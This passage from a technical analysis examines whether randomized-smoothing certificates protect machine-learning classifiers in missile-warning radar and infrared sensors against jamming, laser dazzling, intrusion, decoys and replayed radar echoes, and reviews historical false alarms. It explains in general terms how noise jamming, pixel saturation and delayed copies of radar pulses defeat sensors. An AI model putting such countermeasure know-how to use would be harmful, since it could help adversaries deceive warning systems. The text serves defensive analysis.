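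The same radius can correspond to different disturbance strengths relative to the signal. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) apply this conversion to sound recordings in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. At one noise level, a set of spoken words and a set of environmental sounds had the same median radius, about 0.008. That radius covered disturbances 84 dB weaker than the words but 91 dB weaker than the environmental sounds. Clip length alone accounts for the 7 dB difference, because the environmental clips last five seconds instead of one, so they contain five times the energy at the same loudness.

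The two medians match because both are at the sampling ceiling, which is 3.2σ for 10,000 votes and an error probability of 0.001. Raising σ eightfold lowered the figure for spoken words to 66 dB with almost no loss of accuracy, but a disturbance 66 dB weaker than a signal has only about one four-millionth of the signal's power.

### A jammer carried on the target

The jamming-to-signal ratio changes with distance. In the textbook case, the target carries the jammer, so the echo and the jamming come from the same range, r.

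1. The radar transmits power P, and its antenna concentrates that power towards the target by a factor G, the gain. By the time the pulse reaches the target it has spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so the power per square metre there is PG/(4πr²).
2. The target scatters some of this power back. Its radar cross-section, A, is the area that would account for the strength of the echo. The echo spreads out over a second sphere on its way back and arrives with a power per square metre of PGA/(4πr²)².
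3. The jammer transmits power Pj with gain Gj. Its signal travels only one way and arrives with PjGj/(4πr²).

The same antenna collects both signals, so its size cancels out of the ratio:

J/S = (Pj × Gj × 4πr²) / (P × G × A).

This assumes that all the jammer's power falls within the frequencies the receiver accepts. The echo weakens with the fourth power of range because the radar signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, but the jamming weakens only with the square. The ratio of jamming to echo therefore rises with the square of range, and doubling the range adds 6 dB.

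Since the norm is the square root of energy, the ratio of the jamming's norm to the echo's grows in proportion to range. As an invented example, if the jamming is 20 dB stronger than the echo at 1,000 km, the two are equal at 100 km. The jamming fits inside the certified radius only when the target is within about 5.8 km (1,000/172), which is too close for early warning.

Increasing the radar's transmitted power tenfold lowers the ratio by only 10 dB. The gap at 1,000 km is 44.7 dB, so closing it with power alone would take roughly 30,000 times as much.

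### Filtering and pulse integration

Radars usually detect a target by adding up the echoes from many pulses, which is called integration. If the processor lines the echoes up correctly, their amplitude grows in proportion to the number of pulses, n. Random noise partly cancels and grows only as √n, so integration lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio by a factor of n. With 100 pulses, noise jamming that was 20 dB stronger than the echo becomes equal to it, but the jamming is still 17 times the certified radius. Reducing it to the radius would take about 30,000 pulses.

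Integration doesn't strengthen the certificate relative to the echo. Suppose engineers average 100 pulses and certify the average at a radius of 0.58. An attacker who could add the same disturbance to every pulse would move the average by the full amount, because nothing would cancel. The certificate therefore still covers only disturbances at least 24.7 dB weaker than the echo, as it did for one pulse. Integration does shrink random jamming before it reaches the classifier, but not the imitations of the radar's own pulses that a jammer uses to create false targets.

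*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing with a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly varying part of a signal and weakens the rest. If the filter comes after the smoothing noise, it counts as part of the base classifier, and the usual radius applies to the unfiltered signal. If it comes before the noise, the radius applies to the filtered signal, and dividing it by the filter's Lipschitz constant gives a radius for the original signal. A filter that doubles some part of its input can therefore halve the radius. A filter that passes some frequencies at full strength and amplifies none has a constant of 1, so the radius stays the same, because an attacker could put the whole disturbance into the frequencies that pass.

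### Raw samples, processed images and tracks

A smoothing certificate applies to whatever list of numbers the engineers added noise to. In a radar, this could be the raw samples, an image computed from them, or a track, which is the estimated path of the target. Park and colleagues argue that a radius is underspecified unless the engineers state which of these they used.

In their experiments on environmental sounds, adding the noise to processed features gave a certified accuracy of 68.4 per cent at any radius above zero, compared with 65.5 per cent for adding it to the waveform. Comparing these scores can mislead, because the higher one applies to changes in the features, which record the energy in each frequency band on a logarithmic scale. No simple formula converts it into a statement about sound reaching the microphone.

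The same problem would arise with a radar image whose pixels are in decibels. A certified radius of 3 on that image would let one pixel's power double, whether the pixel was bright or faint. Doubling a bright pixel takes far more interference, so the radius doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of jamming. The connection to jamming is even less direct when the classifier's input is a track. A certificate might prove that the label stays the same if the estimated position moves by 500 metres, but it wouldn't show how much jamming moves the estimate that far. Strong jamming may also prevent the radar from forming a track at all, and then the classifier has no input to certify.

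Receivers also alter strong signals before any software processes them. Many reduce their amplification when the input is too large. If such a receiver scales the jammed signal from the example back to a norm of 10, the result is 13.4 units from the clean echo, or 23 times the radius instead of 172. This scaling reduces the distance but not the ratio of jamming to echo, because it shrinks both to a tenth of their former size.

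Other receivers clip, replacing every value above a maximum with the maximum. When Park and colleagues clipped their noisy recordings, the waveform changed by more than 230 times the size of the noise they had added, and certified accuracy on spoken words fell from 92 to 80 per cent. Most of the change came from clipping the recordings themselves, which were too loud for the limit. The proof remains valid for the clipper and classifier together but not for the classifier alone, which matters if a contractor certifies one version and installs another.

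### Certified classifiers for radio signals

Research on smoothing for radio has concentrated on classifiers that identify a signal's type of modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information on a wave. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, used the public dataset RML2016.10a, which has 220,000 signals of 11 modulation types. Each signal is 128 pairs of numbers long.

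Most of Kim and colleagues' work concerns attacks. An attacker's radio signal fades and loses power on its way to the receiver, and they found that a disturbance designed without allowing for this failed to fool the classifier. A disturbance designed for one receiver worked there but not at another. Someone altering a digital photograph doesn't face this obstacle.

The defence added noise with a σ of 0.001 and took a vote of 20 noisy copies. In the first of two reported examples, 14 copies of a signal altered by an attacker got the correct label and six got the attacker's, so the classifier abstained. In the second, all 20 copies of another altered signal got the correct label, and the classifier returned it with 95 per cent confidence. This quick kind of vote gives a label without a radius. By the standard formula, 20 unanimous votes at that noise level and confidence would support a radius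 of about 0.0011 at most.

Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset with 10,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001. They plot certified accuracy against radius and report that smoothing with the filter placed after the noise did better than adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples. They chose a noise level of 0.001, but it is unclear whether this is the standard deviation, as their formulas imply, or the variance, as their text says. If it is the standard deviation, no certified radius can exceed 0.0032, which is smaller than every attack they tested (L2 sizes from 0.005 to 0.03). If it is the variance, the ceiling is about 0.10, and all of those attacks could fall within a certified radius.

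Their clearest result doesn't depend on this. Under two standard attacks, the filter and added noise together raised accuracy by about 19 and 18 per cent on average. These improvements were measured against those particular attacks and aren't guaranteed for others. For most signal types, the filter removed more of the attack than of the signal, but it cut single-sideband signals by almost 10 dB. After filtering, the average signal-to-perturbation ratio was 15.61 dB, so the attacks had about one thirty-sixth of the signal's power.

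Papers in this field usually study weak attacks. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) uses an attack 20 dB weaker than the signal as its benchmark, because such an attack does serious damage and its low power makes it hard to detect. Scaled to the invented echo, that attack has a norm of 1.0, which exceeds the certified radius of 0.58. Jamming 20 dB stronger than the signal has 10,000 times the benchmark's power.

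*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested classifiers that recognise people and their movements from how they disturb Wi-Fi signals, and included randomized smoothing among the defences. Attacks succeeded far less often when their perturbations had to obey the physics of radio propagation. A norm ball can therefore contain many signals that no transmitter could produce at the receiver, while excluding a strong jamming signal that is easy to detect.

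These studies address a problem very different from missile warning. A modulation classifier labels a communications signal. A warning radar looks for a faint echo of its own pulse among noise and other objects, and may have only a few pulses in which to decide. The studied attacks disguise one signal as another, whereas a noise jammer can succeed simply by hiding the echo. The mathematics applies to radar samples without change, but the studies' accuracies and choice of attack strength do not carry over.

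### Dazzling and saturated pixels

Dazzling works because each pixel in an optical sensor has a fixed maximum value. Once a pixel reaches that maximum, extra light no longer changes its value.

In a hypothetical infrared frame of 64 by 64 pixels, 0 is dark, 1 is the maximum, and the background is 0.1 everywhere. A laser that saturates the whole frame changes each of the 4,096 pixels by 0.9. The L2 size of the change is therefore 0.9 × √4,096 = 57.6, about 99 times the certified radius of 0.58.

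The certificate doesn't cover the saturation of even one pixel, which is a change of 0.9. If the light is spread evenly, the certificate covers a rise of only 0.009 in each pixel, less than one per cent of the scale. More noise would not solve the problem, because at the sampling ceiling of about 3.8σ, a radius of 57.6 would need a σ of about 15, fifteen times the whole brightness scale. Certificates designed for changes confined to a small patch handle partial dazzling better.

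Even a perfect certification method could not cover full saturation, because saturation destroys information. For example, raising four pixels in the invented frame from 0.1 to 0.8 adds a plume. Dazzling the frames with and without the plume sets every pixel in both to 1, so a classifier must give them the same label. Certificates covering full saturation would guarantee that each frame kept its original label when dazzled. Both guarantees could hold only if the classifier gave the two original frames the same label, which would make it useless.

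The same reasoning limits certificates even without dazzling. The two original frames are 1.4 units apart, so if the classifier labels both correctly, their certified balls can't overlap and the two radii can't add up to more than 1.4. For a fainter plume, with the four pixels at 0.2, the frames are 0.2 apart and the radii average at most 0.1. Cullen and colleagues make the related point that a user learns little from a reported radius of 2 without some idea of how far apart ordinary inputs are.

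A dazzled frame can have a valid certificate if the classifier labels an all-white frame "no launch" and gives the same label to every frame within the certified radius. Software can easily detect the dazzling by counting the pixels at their maximum value, but a certificate does not include that check.

The likelihood of such an attack depends on lasers and orbits. In *Challenges to Security in Space* (2022), the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China already had a limited ability to use lasers against satellite sensors and might field more powerful systems in the second half of the 2020s. That assessment is several years old and covers satellites in general. Distance gives warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit some protection, because a laser beam spreads as it travels. The same laser delivers about 5,000 times less light per square metre at 36,000 km than at 500 km. However,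 a warning sensor is built to detect faint heat, so it may need less light to saturate.

### The dispute over norm balls

Jamming and dazzling easily exceed the certified radius, which raises the question of why anyone certifies norm balls. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the usual rules, under which an attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly, had little to do with security. They could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attacker would have to make an imperceptible change.

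"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" points out that real attackers choose the easiest method that works. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket can coat the licence plate with a spray that overexposes the photograph, which would make the plate unreadable to people as well as computers. The spray works much like dazzling, and its user has no reason to keep the change to the image small.

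They also tested a defence for handwritten digits that was then the best under the standard rules and could withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. It failed every time when they altered only the background and left each digit readable. An attack that drew one line across the image at a random angle typically needed six tries to find an error. Distance is generally a poor guide to whether an image's meaning has changed. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm.

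In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that it is. They accept that real attackers have other options but treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for any model in a security-critical role. A classifier whose label flips after a meaningless change, they argue, is relying on something irrelevant to the task. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", whereas a norm ball is precise enough to support a proof. For attacks inside the ball, a proof ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it.

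Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument on jamming and dazzling. An adversary trying to hide a launch doesn't care whether the crew notices the jamming, as long as the radar can't detect the missile through it. An adversary trying to fake an attack needs a signal that believably resembles a missile, but it doesn't have to resemble what the sensor would otherwise have recorded. Mangal and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they write that a model can't reasonably be expected to keep its answer when a change alters what the input means.

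The minimum requirement still has some value for missile warning, even without an adversary. Sensors drift, calibrations are imperfect and compression alters pixels slightly, so it helps to have a label that survives every small change. The two sides disagree mainly about the trade-off with accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues hold that a defence which increases ordinary errors should be assumed to make a system less secure, because an attacker can wait for an error. Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in theory, as long as inputs with different true labels are at least twice the certified radius apart. Bright plumes probably meet that condition, but faint ones may not, as the frames 0.2 apart show. An engineer could therefore reasonably want a certificate for bright events but refuse to give up sensitivity to get one for faint events.

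### An intruder inside the processing chain

Norm balls are a much better model of an intruder who has broken into the computers between the sensor and the classifier and can rewrite the data. Mangal and colleagues mention the objection that the standard threat model gives attackers too much power, because it lets them set every input value exactly as they like. An intruder in the right place does have that control, which a jammer lacks.

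The intruder may also have a reason to keep the change small, because operators might look at the same frame, conventional software might process it in parallel, and investigators might examine it later. An alteration that flips the learned classifier's label but leaves the picture looking normal would be valuable to the intruder. This is close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues were unable to find.

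Their argument is still persuasive, though, because an intruder with that much access could replace the whole frame with another plausible one, or leave the frame alone and change the label after the classifier produces it. The certified radius does not protect against either attack. The intruder might also be able to read the certificates. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to find where a label is easiest to change, and recommend sharing them only with people who have trusted access to the model.

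The certificate becomes useful when something else limits how much an intruder can change a frame. For example, a second copy of each frame might travel by a separate route, with software raising an alarm when the two copies differ by more than 0.3 in the L2 norm. (Some tolerance is necessary if the two routes compress the data differently.) An intruder who controls only one route can then alter a frame by up to 0.3 without setting off the alarm. If the classifier's certified radius at the altered frame is 0.58, the original frame lies inside the certified ball. Apart from the stated chance of error, the original would therefore have received the same label, whatever undetected change the intruder made.

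That guarantee depends on the alarm as much as on the certificate. If the alarm's tolerance were 0.7, an undetected change could fall outside the radius. If both copies carried a digital signature that the intruder couldn't forge, the software could reject any alteration, however small, and the certificate would add little. If a laser had dazzled the sensor before either copy was made, the copies would match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the dazzling.

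## Why decoys and replayed signals escape input certificates

Jamming and dazzling fall outside a certified radius because they are too strong. A decoy or a replayed signal can be much weaker and still deceive the system, because it gives the classifier data that look like a real launch, and "launch" may even be the most reasonable label for those data.

Suppose a small hot source raises a block of 3 by 3 pixels in the invented 64 by 64 infrared frame from the background level of 0.1 to 1.0. Nine pixels change by 0.9 each, so the L2 size of the change is 0.9 × √9 = 2.7. Saturating the whole frame was a change of 57.6, about 21 times as large. The frame is identical whether the source is a rocket's plume or something else that puts the same light on the same nine pixels.

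To certify a radius of 2.7, smoothing with 100,000 votes would need a noise level of at least 0.7, compared with about 15 for the dazzled frame. That radius is achievable, but a certificate wide enough to cover the imitation would make the classifier miss real launches.

### Identical data get identical labels

The argument has four steps:

1. A classifier's label depends only on its input, so identical data get the same label. (Smoothing adds random noise, but identical data still have the same chance of each label.)
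2. If an imitation produces exactly the same frame as a real launch, the classifier has to treat them alike. It either labels both "launch" and raises a false alarm, or labels both "no launch" and misses a real missile. No amount of training can change this.
3. Suppose engineers try to prevent the false alarm by extending the certificate around the empty frame, which the classifier labels "no launch", to a radius of 2.7. The imitation is then inside the certified set, so it also gets the label "no launch".
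4. The frame with the real plume is the same frame, so it is inside the set too. The certificate now guarantees that the classifier will ignore a real launch.

The certificate also depends only on the input, not on where the data came from, so a perfect imitation gets the same certified radius as the launch it copies. A replayed recording of a bright, clear launch could therefore have a large radius.

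This argument applies only to the data the classifier receives. A second sensor, or a reliable record of when a signal was made, could distinguish a launch from a replay. Methods that detect replays rely on this kind of extra evidence.

Even a small certificate around an empty frame, with a radius of 0.58, guarantees the label "no launch" for any 3 by 3 source that raises each of its pixels by 0.19 or less, because 0.19 × √9 is 0.57. This is useful if the source is a patch of warm cloud, but a faint plume would get the same label.

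### Classifiers that ignore too much

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes a trade-off between two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if a meaningless change to the input alters its answer, which certificates are meant to prevent. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when a change alters the true label.

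The trade-off arises because the distance between two inputs doesn't always match the difference in their meaning. Slight sensor drift could raise every pixel in the invented frame by 0.05, an L2 change of 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2. The bright plume changes the frame by only 2.7, so any L2 certificate that covers the drift must also cover the plume. The L-infinity norm handles this pair better, because the drift measures 0.05 and the plume 0.9, but a single faulty pixel stuck at 1.0 also measures 0.9. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches meaning is as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

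They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, using a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to turn them into other digits. For 88 per cent of the edited images, at least 70 per cent of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the people on only 12 per cent. The proof was sound, and the classifier had mostly kept the original label as certified, but that label was no longer right.

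An automated version of the attack was less effective. It changed people's answers on 37 of 100 images, and the classifier agreed with people on about 60 per cent of the full set. Every robust classifier in the study did worse on the successfully altered images than an undefended one, and training against larger changes made the problem worse.

Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this fault, because it counts the original label as correct throughout the ball. The standard digit images are also clean and centred, so a classifier can ignore large changes and still score well on them. A classifier that ignores faint plumes could likewise get high certified accuracy on a missile-warning test set made up of bright launches and empty scenes.

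In the experiment, a digit's true label is determined by what people see in the picture, whereas in missile warning it depends on whether a launch occurred, and two identical frames can have different causes. The trade-off still applies, because a real launch could also produce the frame that imitates one.

### When the imitation is imperfect

The argument so far assumes a perfect copy, which is rare. Real launches also differ from one another, so engineers look for a discriminant, a measurement on which launches and imitations tend to differ. Suppose, for example, that the values for launches and imitations follow bell curves of the same width, and engineers set a threshold that 99 per cent of real launches pass. The share of imitations that also pass then depends on the gap between the two averages.

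| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Imitations that pass as launches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 5% |

A good discriminant is therefore a property that an imitator finds hard to copy and that the sensor can measure precisely.

A norm-bounded certificate can prevent a classifier from using a small difference to tell an imitation from a real launch. Suppose an imitation is 0.3 away from the frame of a real plume, and that frame has a certified radius of 0.58 for the label "launch". The imitation is within that radius, so the certificate guarantees that it will be labelled "launch" too. To make the classifier reject imitations this close, engineers have to accept a smaller certified radius around the real launch.

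### Imitating a burning rocket

A rocket's engines burn only during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). A satellite takes many images in that time, and the plume moves across them as the rocket accelerates.

A stationary fire could match a plume in one frame but not in the whole sequence. In an invented 100-frame example, a sequence with a moving 3 by 3 plume differs from an empty scene by an L2 distance of 27. If the plume has moved away from the fire's position in nearly every frame, the plume and fire sequences are about 38 apart. A classifier that receives the whole sequence can therefore tell them apart, even with a fairly large certified radius. A classifier that receives one frame at a time can't use this separation, and a certificate for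 its label doesn't cover motion.

An imitator would have to reproduce the plume's brightness and path for several minutes to deceive a classifier that uses the whole sequence. The most convincing way to do this is to launch a rocket, but then the label "launch" would be correct. The deception would be about the rocket's purpose or payload, which a plume classifier doesn't measure.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on space systems, describes decoys and emitters that mimic a missile's heat, radar echo and trajectory. These are meant to distract the defence or use up its interceptors. According to the entry, the false scene goes through normal detection and tracking and is treated as real until a later step identifies it as fake. The entry describes the technique in general terms and does not establish that anyone has fooled a warning satellite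 this way.

### Decoys in space

Decoys are a more established problem in the midcourse phase, after the engines stop. According to the American Physical Society, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. The warhead travels through space with the spent final stage, other debris and possibly decoys. Without air resistance, light and heavy objects follow the same path, so a decoy can be much lighter than a warhead.

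Several physical differences might still give a decoy away:

- Air slows light objects faster. If a decoy has the same size and shape as a warhead but one hundredth of its mass, it slows down 100 times as quickly at the same speed. This test comes late, because the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.
- A heavy object changes temperature slowly, while a thin shell warms or cools quickly when it enters sunlight or shadow.
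- The distribution of mass affects how an object spins and wobbles, which can show up as fluctuations in its radar echo.
- A radar that observes the moment of release may be able to tell which object is which.

In *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) argued that an attacker could hide most of these differences. The study came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Security Studies Program. In one method they analysed, called anti-simulation, the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy instead of making decoys look like the warhead. For example, the warhead might travel inside one of many similar balloons. The attacker could also make every object slightly different, so that the defence could not find the warhead by looking for the odd one out.

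Anti-simulation matters for the indistinguishability argument because the attacker can change the appearance of the warhead as well as the decoys. A classifier trained on bare warheads may never receive data that look like one. The study concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned American defence.

Defence advocates replied that the countermeasures were much harder to build than to imagine. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence engineer, made this argument while agreeing with the calculations he had checked. He also expected the defence to improve once intelligence or flight tests revealed what the attacker had. Rubin circulated his critique informally, and it is known mainly from the passages his opponents, Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000), quoted in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report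 on Countermeasures"*. They answered that a country able to build a nuclear missile would already have the necessary engineers, and that the United States might know little about the decoys in advance.

The Pentagon made a similar case shortly before it deployed its present system in 2004. Wade Boese reported for the Arms Control Association that the Pentagon argued near-term adversaries were unlikely to build effective decoys, and later defences would destroy missiles before they could release any.

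*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives historical examples. Britain's Chevaline programme, which developed countermeasures for its submarine missiles, was expensive and slow. In a 1961 Soviet test, operators distinguished inflatable decoys from the missile and intercepted it. But that account comes from the defence system's chief designer, and the institute that built the decoys reported that its later tests had impressed the state commission. CSIS also notes that American decoy work in the 1960s struggled enough that many engineers came to prefer putting several warheads on each missile.

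Some defence advocates doubt that decoys will remain difficult to build. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* predicts that North Korean or Iranian countermeasures may become as sophisticated as Russia's or China's.

The American Physical Society's assessment, first published in 2022 and revised in February 2025, largely supports the critics. It finds that no American system has been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed the first edition's finding, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Lamb, who chaired the study, cited the revised report again in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), a seminar on President Trump's planned missile shield.

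The assessment's evidence on decoys is only partly independent of Sessler and colleagues. It relies on their claim that balloons can match a warhead's appearance to infrared, radar and visible-light sensors, and Steve Fetter worked on both studies. Its account of the flight tests is more informative. As of 2021, no test of the system that protects the continental United States had included complex countermeasures. When tests did include decoys, the organisers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. Such tests don't measure how the system would perform against decoys that closely resemble the target.

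JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, took a position between the two sides in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) quotes its judgement that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at a reasonable cost. It also reports that JASON thought much remained to be learned about how practical and effective such countermeasures were. JASON's position seems the fairest reading of the public record. Close imitation in space is physically possible, but there is little evidence that any particular country has achieved it.

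The dispute matters less for warning than for interception. An interceptor has to hit the right object, whereas a warning crew mainly needs to know that missiles are coming and where they are going. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) left out the boost phase because telling objects apart is less important there. Decoys released in space don't create a false launch, since a real missile carried them. But they can make an attack look larger, so a classifier that counts warheads could give the command centre a wrong number even though that number is certified as stable.

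### False radar echoes

An electronic decoy can imitate a target without physically resembling it. A radar calculates range as c × t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If a device records the pulse and sends back a copy after an extra delay, the copy looks like an echo from farther away. An extra delay of 100 microseconds adds 15 km to the measured range.

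Unlike noise jamming, a copied pulse only has to be as strong as a real echo, and integration doesn't weaken it, because it has the shape the receiver is designed to detect. Sessler and colleagues point out that a device that transmits copied pulses can therefore use very little power.

A false echo with the same strength and shape as a real one changes an empty stretch of the radar's recording by the same amount, an L2 norm of 10 in the earlier example. A certificate that made the classifier ignore the false echo would also make it ignore a real target at that range, as with the plume.

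A device can't retransmit a radar pulse before receiving it, so a false target normally appears farther from the radar than the device. Making one appear closer requires predicting the radar's next pulse, which is harder if the pulses vary. CSIS reports that in the 1961 Soviet trials, changing how the radar sent its pulses defeated a jamming system. A series of false echoes also has to follow a path that a missile could fly, which software can test against the laws of motion. A norm-bounded certificate for one radar recording doesn't include either of these defenses.

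### False alarms in 1979, 1983 and 1995

There is no public record of an adversary deceiving a strategic warning system with a replay or a decoy launch. The closest comparisons are three false alarms, but nobody was trying to deceive the crews, and the accounts don't involve a learned classifier.

In November 1979, a technician at NORAD mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into a computer running the early-warning programs. The computer warned of a Soviet nuclear strike, launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. Officers then examined the raw satellite data, checked with the radar sites, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert (Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su, 2023, *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-Building Measures*).

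The 1979 incident was close to a replay, except that the tape held a simulated attack instead of a recording of a real one. The data were convincing because their makers had designed them to resemble an attack. They entered the system after the sensors, so a certificate on a classifier at the satellite ground station would have remained valid but wouldn't have prevented the false alarm. The officers had clean raw data for comparison. A signal replayed into the sensor would have contaminated those data too, so the incident doesn't show that crews could detect such a replay.

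A similar mistake in October 1962 shows how much depended on comparing one radar with another. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The combination confused them, and they reported an attack. Saalman and colleagues note that the overlapping radars that should have been used to check the report were not operating.

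In September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites reported a small number of incoming American missiles, probably because of sunlight glinting at an unusual angle. Some of the officers on duty doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles. One of them waited for confirmation from the ground-based part of the warning system before alerting his superiors, but no confirmation came.

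The glint resembles a decoy because the sensor measured real light from a harmless source. It shows that the Oko software of the time could classify a natural scene as a launch, but it doesn't prove that the glint and a plume produced identical data. Software that examined changes in brightness or movement more carefully might have distinguished them, in which case the fault lay in the classifier, not in the limits of the data. A norm-bounded certificate would not have revealed that fault, because such a certificate doesn't test whether a label is correct.

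On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar operators detected the rocket, whose flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

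A classifier that labelled this event "rocket launch" would have been right, and a certificate for that label could have been sound, but treating the label as evidence of an attack would have been a mistake. Tracking eventually showed that the rocket was not an attacking missile, so the case shows only that the two can look alike for the first few minutes of flight. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

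## Certificates for other kinds of input change

Engineers can certify any set of inputs that they can define exactly and reason about. A norm ball is the most common choice, but another set might suit missile warning better. In the invented infrared frame, any L2 certificate that covered a slight sensor drift in every pixel also had to cover the bright plume. A set that contains only uniform changes in brightness covers the drift and leaves out the plume.

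### Brightness, blur and rotation

Many physical changes alter every pixel but depend on only one or two numbers, such as an angle or a brightness shift. If φ(x, α) is the frame x after a change of size α, the certified set is

{φ(x, α) : α in S},

meaning every frame that a change within the allowed range S can produce from x. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, gave a general method for certifying such sets. The initials stand for transformation-specific smoothing.

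Brightness is the simplest case because a shift of 0.1 followed by a shift of 0.2 equals a shift of 0.3. Engineers can make many copies of the frame, shift the brightness of each copy by one random amount, and count the votes. An attacker's shift only moves the centre of those random amounts, so the usual formula gives a radius in units of brightness. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and pA is 0.99, the radius is 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. A uniform shift of 0.47 changes the frame by an L2 distance of 30, roughly 50 times the earlier radius of 0.58.

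These random shifts also preserve the contrast between a plume and its background, whereas noise in every pixel can hide a faint plume. (For uniform brightness alone, engineers could skip the smoothing. Subtracting the frame's average brightness before classification cancels any such shift exactly.)

The proof fails when pixels saturate, because successive brightness shifts no longer combine into their sum. A pixel at 0.8 that rises by 0.4 stops at the maximum of 1, and lowering it by 0.4 afterwards gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. The TSS formula for brightness and contrast, e^k × (x + b), adds b to every pixel and multiplies the result by a positive factor, but doesn't cap it at a maximum. A certificate of this kind therefore covers a change in a sensor's gain only until pixels begin to saturate.

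Gaussian blur adds up in a similar way, but rotation doesn't, because software has to estimate each new pixel from its neighbours. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many sampled angles and certify an ordinary L2 ball around each result. They also calculate how far the picture at any angle in between could be from the nearest sample. If that distance is smaller than every certified radius, the balls cover the whole range of angles.

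The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under the strongest attacks they tried.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Ordinary classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
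| Blur, sideways shift, brightness and contrast | smaller ranges | 32.8% | 4.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The benefit is large for brightness and blur. For scaling, the certified classifier got only 36.4 per cent right under the same kind of attack, well below the ordinary classifier. A buyer would give up accuracy against known attacks for a proof that also covers unknown ones.

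Real changes rarely follow a formula exactly, so Li and colleagues also certified combinations that allow an additional L2 change of up to 0.05. On ImageNet, this lowered certified accuracy for rotation and brightness together by only 0.2 percentage points, to 26.6 per cent. However, the allowance is tiny, at less than 0.001 per pixel when spread evenly over the invented infrared frame.

The ranges that suit photographs may also be wrong for infrared data. Blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels would reduce the peak of the 3 by 3 plume from 0.9 above the background to about 0.04. To be certified against that much blur, the classifier would have to recognise a very faint smudge as a launch.

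*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses an idea related to TSS for synthetic-aperture radar, which builds images from the echoes a moving antenna receives. The classifier votes on computer-generated views of the scene instead of copies with added noise. This improved accuracy on unaltered images and under every attack in the study, but it took more computation than ordinary smoothing. The accuracies were measured against particular attacks and don't guarantee accuracy against others.

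### Patches and double masking

A patch certificate lets the attacker do anything within one small area of the image and nothing outside it. The set is

{r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′},

where r is a grid with zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere, x′ is any image, and ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The patch can be anywhere, but the engineers must assume a maximum size in advance. How strongly the attacker changes the pixels inside it doesn't matter.

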